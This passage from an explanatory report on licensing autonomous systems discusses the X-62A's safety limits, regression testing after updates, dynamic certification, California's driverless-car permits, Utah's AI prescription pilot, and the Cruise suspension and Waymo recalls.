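Project teams may also fall short on monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects operationally, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and the survey concerned a separate memo on responsible AI. Even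 so, a review before fielding can't replace monitoring if many of the risks appear only in use.

### AI agents inside the X-62A's limits

The X-62A programme comes closest in practice to establishing safety before mission testing. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has long used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16, to imitate other aircraft, from a small Cessna to a Boeing 747. Its safety system, which dates from the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning software but did not change the core of the safety system.

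The school can therefore fly AI agents, the programs that choose the aircraft's manoeuvres, before anyone knows whether they perform well. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called them "completely unproven robots" but said every test flight had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, similarly told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that the limits let the school fly immature software that may perform poorly without really endangering the aircraft or crew. The school also checks that the agents follow the rules that apply to human pilots, first in simulation and then in the air.

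In December 2022 AI agents flew 12 tests of advanced fighter manoeuvres, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2023 AI agents flew practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres to build up safety before moving to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, which would leave a safety pilot very little time to correct a mistake.

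The safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the automatic system could have intervened on its own, and Kohler gives no count of automatic interventions. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The flights therefore provide little evidence about the reliability of any one version, but better evidence about the safety system, because its core stayed the same.

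Later flights gave the AI more realistic tasks. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an agent had flown the X-62A through missile-evasion manoeuvres, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. In April, in the HAVE HEAT programme, an agent used a live infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

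The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company, which supplied the sensor and developed the AI, doesn't report the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Even if the agent never failed and the 27 intercepts were independent, they would rule out only a failure rate above about 10%. That would be weak evidence for trusting the agent in combat, but the test team didn't need to trust it because the limits and the safety pilot protected the people involved.

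A second programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, installed an outside supplier's agent on the aircraft. It also tested additional safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by users, Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. A major practical advantage of containment is that the school can try software from several developers without first establishing that each agent is a competent pilot.

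The arrangement is a safety gate in one sense, because the air force decides that a flight is safe enough before it learns how well the agent performs. But the decision covers the aircraft, limits, safety pilot and airspace together. It establishes that an agent is unlikely to hurt anyone in those conditions, but not whether it would be safe elsewhere. Engineers would need a new safety case to move the same agent to a drone without the 200 limits or a pilot aboard.

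Practice dogfights also avoid the cargo drone's problem, because if the safety system takes over, the team loses only some test data and can try again. In combat, an aircraft that stopped manoeuvring to steady itself could become an easy target, so limits that make sense in training could endanger a crew on a real mission. The X-62A is strong evidence that engineers can protect people before they measure an AI's performance, but it doesn't show that they can judge the AI's own safety without knowing the mission.

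### What a first gate can certify

An examiner could settle some questions about the cargo drone before anyone considers casualties. The authority would have to revisit other questions when the mission changes.

| Subject | What the first gate can certify | What the authority must judge for each mission |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | The rate in each tested condition, such as dust | The overall rate in the conditions the mission will involve |
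| Estimates of risk | Whether the drone's estimates match what happens | How much risk justifies a wave-off |
| Breaking off | Whether the drone can climb away safely | Who suffers if it does |
| Safety limits | Whether the guard acts in time | Whether its intervention could cause more harm than it prevents |
| People | Whether trained operators can take control | Whether they can still do so under fire or with a patient waiting |

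The drone's risk estimates are particularly worth testing early. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance of an accident for each of 5,000 simulated landings. If about 50 end in accidents, the estimates are accurate at that level of risk, and the authority can set a different threshold for each mission without repeating those tests. If 250 end in accidents, the estimates are five times too low. The drone might then land for the bleeding casualty at an estimated risk of 4%, just under the 5% threshold, when the real risk is nearer 20%.

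US rules already limit when an earlier approval still applies. Under Hegseth's memo, the armed services can't repeat a weapons safety review for the same counter-drone system and use case unless a material change creates new risk. Under Directive 3000.09, a modified weapon needs new senior reviews if its mission, surroundings or targets differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Neither rule applies to an unarmed cargo drone, but an authority could apply the same principle. Collecting casualties is a new use with new risks, so the drone would need another decision even if its software hadn't changed.

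## How a licence is widened, renewed and withdrawn

The cargo drone needed a new licensing decision because its job changed. More often the job stays the same and the developer changes the software, sometimes overnight and on every machine at once. An authority that granted a licence on incomplete evidence then has to decide how much of that evidence still applies. It also needs a way to restrict or withdraw the licence if the machine proves more dangerous than expected.

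### One licence for thousands of copies

A licence for driving software may cover thousands of cars that will all make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas a pilot's licence covers one person, whose bad habits other pilots probably don't share.

Suppose a fault causes a crash once every million miles, and each car drives 150 miles a day. One car would crash because of the fault about once every 18 years, but a fleet of 3,000 would have such a crash every two or three days.

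Identical copies also have advantages. A large fleet reveals a fault quickly, the developer can repair every car with one update, and each car's record is evidence about all the others.

A flight review every 24 months is enough for pilots because they change slowly, but an update can change a car's behaviour overnight. Developers can reduce the danger by updating a few cars first, which exposes faults that cause frequent crashes. If 30 of the 3,000 cars receive a new version, they will cover 4,500 miles a day. A new fault that causes a crash every 10,000 miles would appear in two or three days on average, whereas updating the whole fleet would cause about 45 crashes a day. But the 30 cars would take about seven months to reveal a fault that causes a crash every million miles, so a gradual release gives little protection against rare faults.

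### What triggers a retest, and what it repeats

In IDA's scheme, a licensed system could face retests at fixed intervals, after particular events, or both. These events include upgrades and new ways of using the system. Retests at fixed intervals are useful even when the software has not changed, because its surroundings may have. A monitor could also trigger a "recall" if the system's decisions began to depart from the standard of good behaviour.

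The retest is a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Tate and colleagues warn that every design change requires work to make the change and more work to relicense the result, possibly with different limits.

A better total score isn't enough for an update to pass. If the old version of a car's software failed 50 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 30, the update may have fixed 40 failures and introduced 20 new ones. If all 20 involve people in wheelchairs, the authority should refuse the update.

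Directive 3000.09 sets retesting rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, testers must check that a change hasn't degraded critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. They also look for new operating states and test each new or revised state separately. If the change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need operational testing again. For example, testers would test a new "wait for permission" mode separately, but a new rule for leaving that mode could require retesting the whole system because it could affect everything the weapon does next.

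### An update to perception but not to braking

A hypothetical delivery car travels at 15 metres per second and slows by 5 metres per second every second when it brakes. It needs 22.5 metres to stop once the brakes are on. The old software takes 0.3 seconds to react to a pedestrian, during which the car travels 4.5 metres, so the car needs 27 metres altogether. In tests, the car always detects pedestrians at least 30 metres away, which leaves 3 metres to spare.

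The developer installs a larger image-recognition network that detects pedestrians at 32 metres. A test of perception alone would show an improvement. But the new network takes 0.7 seconds to react, so the car travels 10.5 metres before braking and, with the same brakes, now needs 33 metres to stop. It would reach the pedestrian at about 3 metres per second.

| Earlier evidence | What the authority can do with it after the update |
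|---|---|
| Track tests of the brakes | Keep it, because the brakes, tyres and weight are the same |
| Proof that the planner never enters space marked as closed | Keep the proof, but check the new map of closed space on which it relies |
| Distance at which the car detects pedestrians | Repeat the tests |
| Delay between detection and braking | Measure it again |
| Rate of unnecessary braking | Measure it again, because a false alarm could cause a crash from behind |
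| Crash record on the road | Count it only in part, because it belongs to the old version |

Evidence about an unchanged component remains valid only if the rest of the system still meets the assumptions behind it. A dependability case makes this easier to check because it records which claims depend on which evidence. The authority could narrow the licence instead of rejecting the update. At 14 metres per second, the car needs only 29.4 metres, which again leaves a margin.

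The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, which separates safety-critical software from the rest so that changes to noncritical parts need less testing. For example, changing a car's passenger display shouldn't require testing another 10,000 driving scenarios. This works only if the noncritical software can't interfere with the safety-critical software. If the display shares a processor with the image-recognition network, a more elaborate display could slow the car's reactions.

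### Systems that learn after approval

Some systems change without an update from the developer. Tate and colleagues describe an autonomous aircraft whose brakes overheat on landing, so it learns to approach more slowly, brake more gently and use more runway. This is sensible on a long runway but could be disastrous on a short one. Tate and colleagues expect licences to limit how much a system may learn and where it may apply what it has learned. Testers can first measure the system's performance with learning switched off to get a baseline for later comparisons.

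Learning can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and starts to avoid all brown surfaces. A system may forget how to handle rare emergencies because its daily work never includes them. Tate and colleagues add that an enemy could teach a system bad habits when little is at stake and exploit them later.

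Their companion volume describes several checks for adaptive software, drawn from work by Menzies and Pecheur. Testers can try the system on data it hasn't seen, track how its learning changes with more data, and filter out abnormal inputs before it learns from them. They can also check that its outputs remain stable and that an observer can understand them.

Tate and colleagues suggest that if a retest shows the system can operate safely in fewer conditions than before, it may be possible to reset it to the state in which it entered service. This requires a saved copy of the approved version. A reset makes sense when the system has learned something harmful and the approved version still suits the system's surroundings. It could be dangerous if a drone had learned to compensate for a worn rotor, because the reset would remove that compensation while the rotor was still worn. In that case,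 the authority should ground the drone until engineers have repaired it.

Separate learning also removes the main advantage of a fleet. If 3,000 cars each learn from their own journeys, they are no longer copies, and evidence about one applies less to the others. A developer can avoid this by collecting the cars' experience, training one new version and submitting it for a regression test like any other update.

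### Dynamic certification

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose an approval that authorities keep revising. Like IDA's licence, it permits stated uses in stated contexts, such as delivering parcels in a suburb. They model it on how the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, first for limited uses under close supervision and then for wider use as evidence accumulates.

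The scheme has three stages. In early-phase testing, engineers use laboratory tests and mathematical models to check that the parts work together and to explore where the system might fail. In transitional testing, they take the system into real settings under close control and deliberately look for hard situations. In confirmatory testing, the system operates within its permitted uses and contexts under heavy monitoring, which authorities gradually reduce as they learn how it behaves. A system can move back a stage as well as forward.

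The proposal's example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its radio link. It could land on a delivery robot below. The engineers begin with a simplified street grid and assume that the chance of losing the link in each step equals the chance of regaining it. Under this assumption, the drone delivers its parcel without hitting the robot at least about 93% of the time.

If later tests show that the two chances differ, the engineers return to the model and treat them separately. They might then permit flights only where the chance of losing the link is at most 15%. The drone might meet this limit in a suburb but not among concrete buildings in a city. The developer could fit a better radio, or the city could add signal towers there. The drone could also avoid the robot, whatever the signal quality, by flying between rooftops and landing only on them, but it might have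 to wait a long time while its battery drains.

The example shows how a model can turn a vague restriction into one that an operator can measure. It doesn't show that the scheme works, because it includes only two machines and no real flights. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a developer may replace a drone's software several times in the month after approval, while an approved tablet stays chemically the same.

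### Permits for cars and prescriptions

California already licenses driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026 and summarises them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and finally applies to deploy them commercially.

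California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the first two stages in detail. Before testing on public roads, the manufacturer must test the car in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads, and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The application must list each car's software version. To remove the safety driver, the manufacturer needs 50,000 autonomous miles across the conditions in which the car will operate, or 500,000 for a heavy lorry. Testing permits last two years, and manufacturers can't charge passengers during testing.

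Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a car that needs no driver must complete another 50,000 miles without one before deployment. The manufacturer also submits a safety case and reports on collisions, hard braking and cars that got stuck in traffic. To change the permit's operating limits later, the manufacturer needs an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles.

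Driving these distances can reveal only frequent problems. At Kalra and Paddock's rate for human drivers, 50,000 miles would produce about 0.1 reported crashes. Software that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 39% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash, and about a 62% chance of completing the 25,000 miles for an amendment without one. Confidence that the car avoids rarer accidents has to come from the safety case.

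Utah is trying a similar approach in medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

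| Scheme | Closest supervision | Looser supervision | Loosest supervision | What allows the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic certification | Laboratory and models | Real settings under engineers' control | Permitted uses with monitoring | Better knowledge of how the system behaves |
| California, driverless cars | Safety driver aboard | No driver and no fares | Commercial service | 50,000 miles at each testing stage and a safety case |
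| Utah, acne prescriptions | Approval before each prescription | Review afterwards | Weekly sample | 100 patients, then 500 |

Utah's numbers are easy to apply, and 500 prescriptions without a serious error would rule out a rate of such errors above about 0.6%. The last stage is much less likely to catch errors. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks ten, and one in 100 is wrong. The physician would take about ten weeks on average to find an error, and by then about 20 patients would have received a bad prescription. An error that common would almost certainly have appeared in the first 500 prescriptions unless an update introduced it later, so the closer reviews should resume after a major update.

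### Suspending Cruise and recalling Waymo's cars

California's best-known withdrawal came under its earlier rules. In August 2023 the DMV asked Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

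The DMV met Cruise the next day, but said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video only on 13 October. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to show regulators the whole video but connection problems had probably interfered, and that staff had not pointed out the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect, saying that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

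The DMV suspended the permits 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the video. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension in effect moved it back to the first stage. The DMV set no end date and said Cruise would have to meet its requirements before returning. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. It never regained the suspended permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

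Recalls are usually less drastic. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and fix it, but it can often fix software remotely while the cars stay in service. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because their software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier after reports of such collisions. Waymo had already updated the cars before the recall.

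In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that could drive past stopped school buses. NHTSA had begun investigating in October after a news report about one car in Atlanta, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 violations. Waymo had updated the software in November, but the district reported more violations afterwards. Before an authority accepts that an update has removed a fault, it needs a test of that fault, followed by evidence from the road.

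California's 2026 rules give the DMV more ways to respond. It can limit a fleet's size, its speed, and where and in what weather it operates, so it can act on a fault that appears in heavy rain without stopping cars on dry roads. PYMNTS reports that the DMV can also revoke authorisation if the vehicles pose an unreasonable safety risk.

The rules also give the DMV more information. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can demand information about risky behaviour, and manufacturers must report system failures and cars that get stuck.

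### Experimenting on the public

A serious objection to copying drug trials on public roads is that a pedestrian who crosses in front of a newly licensed car, unlike a trial volunteer, has not agreed to take part and cannot withdraw. The pedestrian may also get no benefit from the service. The objection applies less to Utah's pilot, where the patient receives the treatment and could see a doctor instead.

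Supporters of staged release reply that some hazards appear only in use. Bakirtzis and colleagues point out that a system may work as designed and still do something its users don't want, which often becomes clear only when untrained people use it. The Marines' sandbags exposed a similar mismatch. Waiting until nobody can find another hazard could also keep a machine off the road when it is already safer than the drivers it would replace.

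The reply is strongest for hazards that nobody could reasonably have found earlier. A stopped school bus isn't one of them, because a developer can park a bus on a test track and switch on its lights. The Cruise crash was much harder to foresee in detail, but engineers could have tested whether the car stayed still after hitting someone.

Critics can reasonably ask for proof that developers have tried every foreseeable hazard in simulation or on a closed track before exposing the public to it. They would also want outside experts to review the safety case, and someone other than the developer to decide when to loosen supervision. California's rules allow the DMV to consult outside experts on the safety case but don't require it.

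Bakirtzis and colleagues ask for close oversight at first, a deliberate search for failures under controlled conditions, and a return to earlier testing when the evidence changes. Limits on fleet size would also help. Suppose an authority knows only that a car averages fewer than one serious crash per million miles. If each car drives 150 miles a day, the expected number of serious crashes in the first 30 days is below 0.45 for a fleet of 100 cars, but could be as high as 13.5 for a fleet of 3,000.

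Both sides need prompt and honest reports of what goes wrong. The DMV relied partly on Cruise to learn what happened in the October crash, and the company's first account left out the most important part. Reports from police officers and school districts let a regulator learn about a fault without relying on the licence holder.
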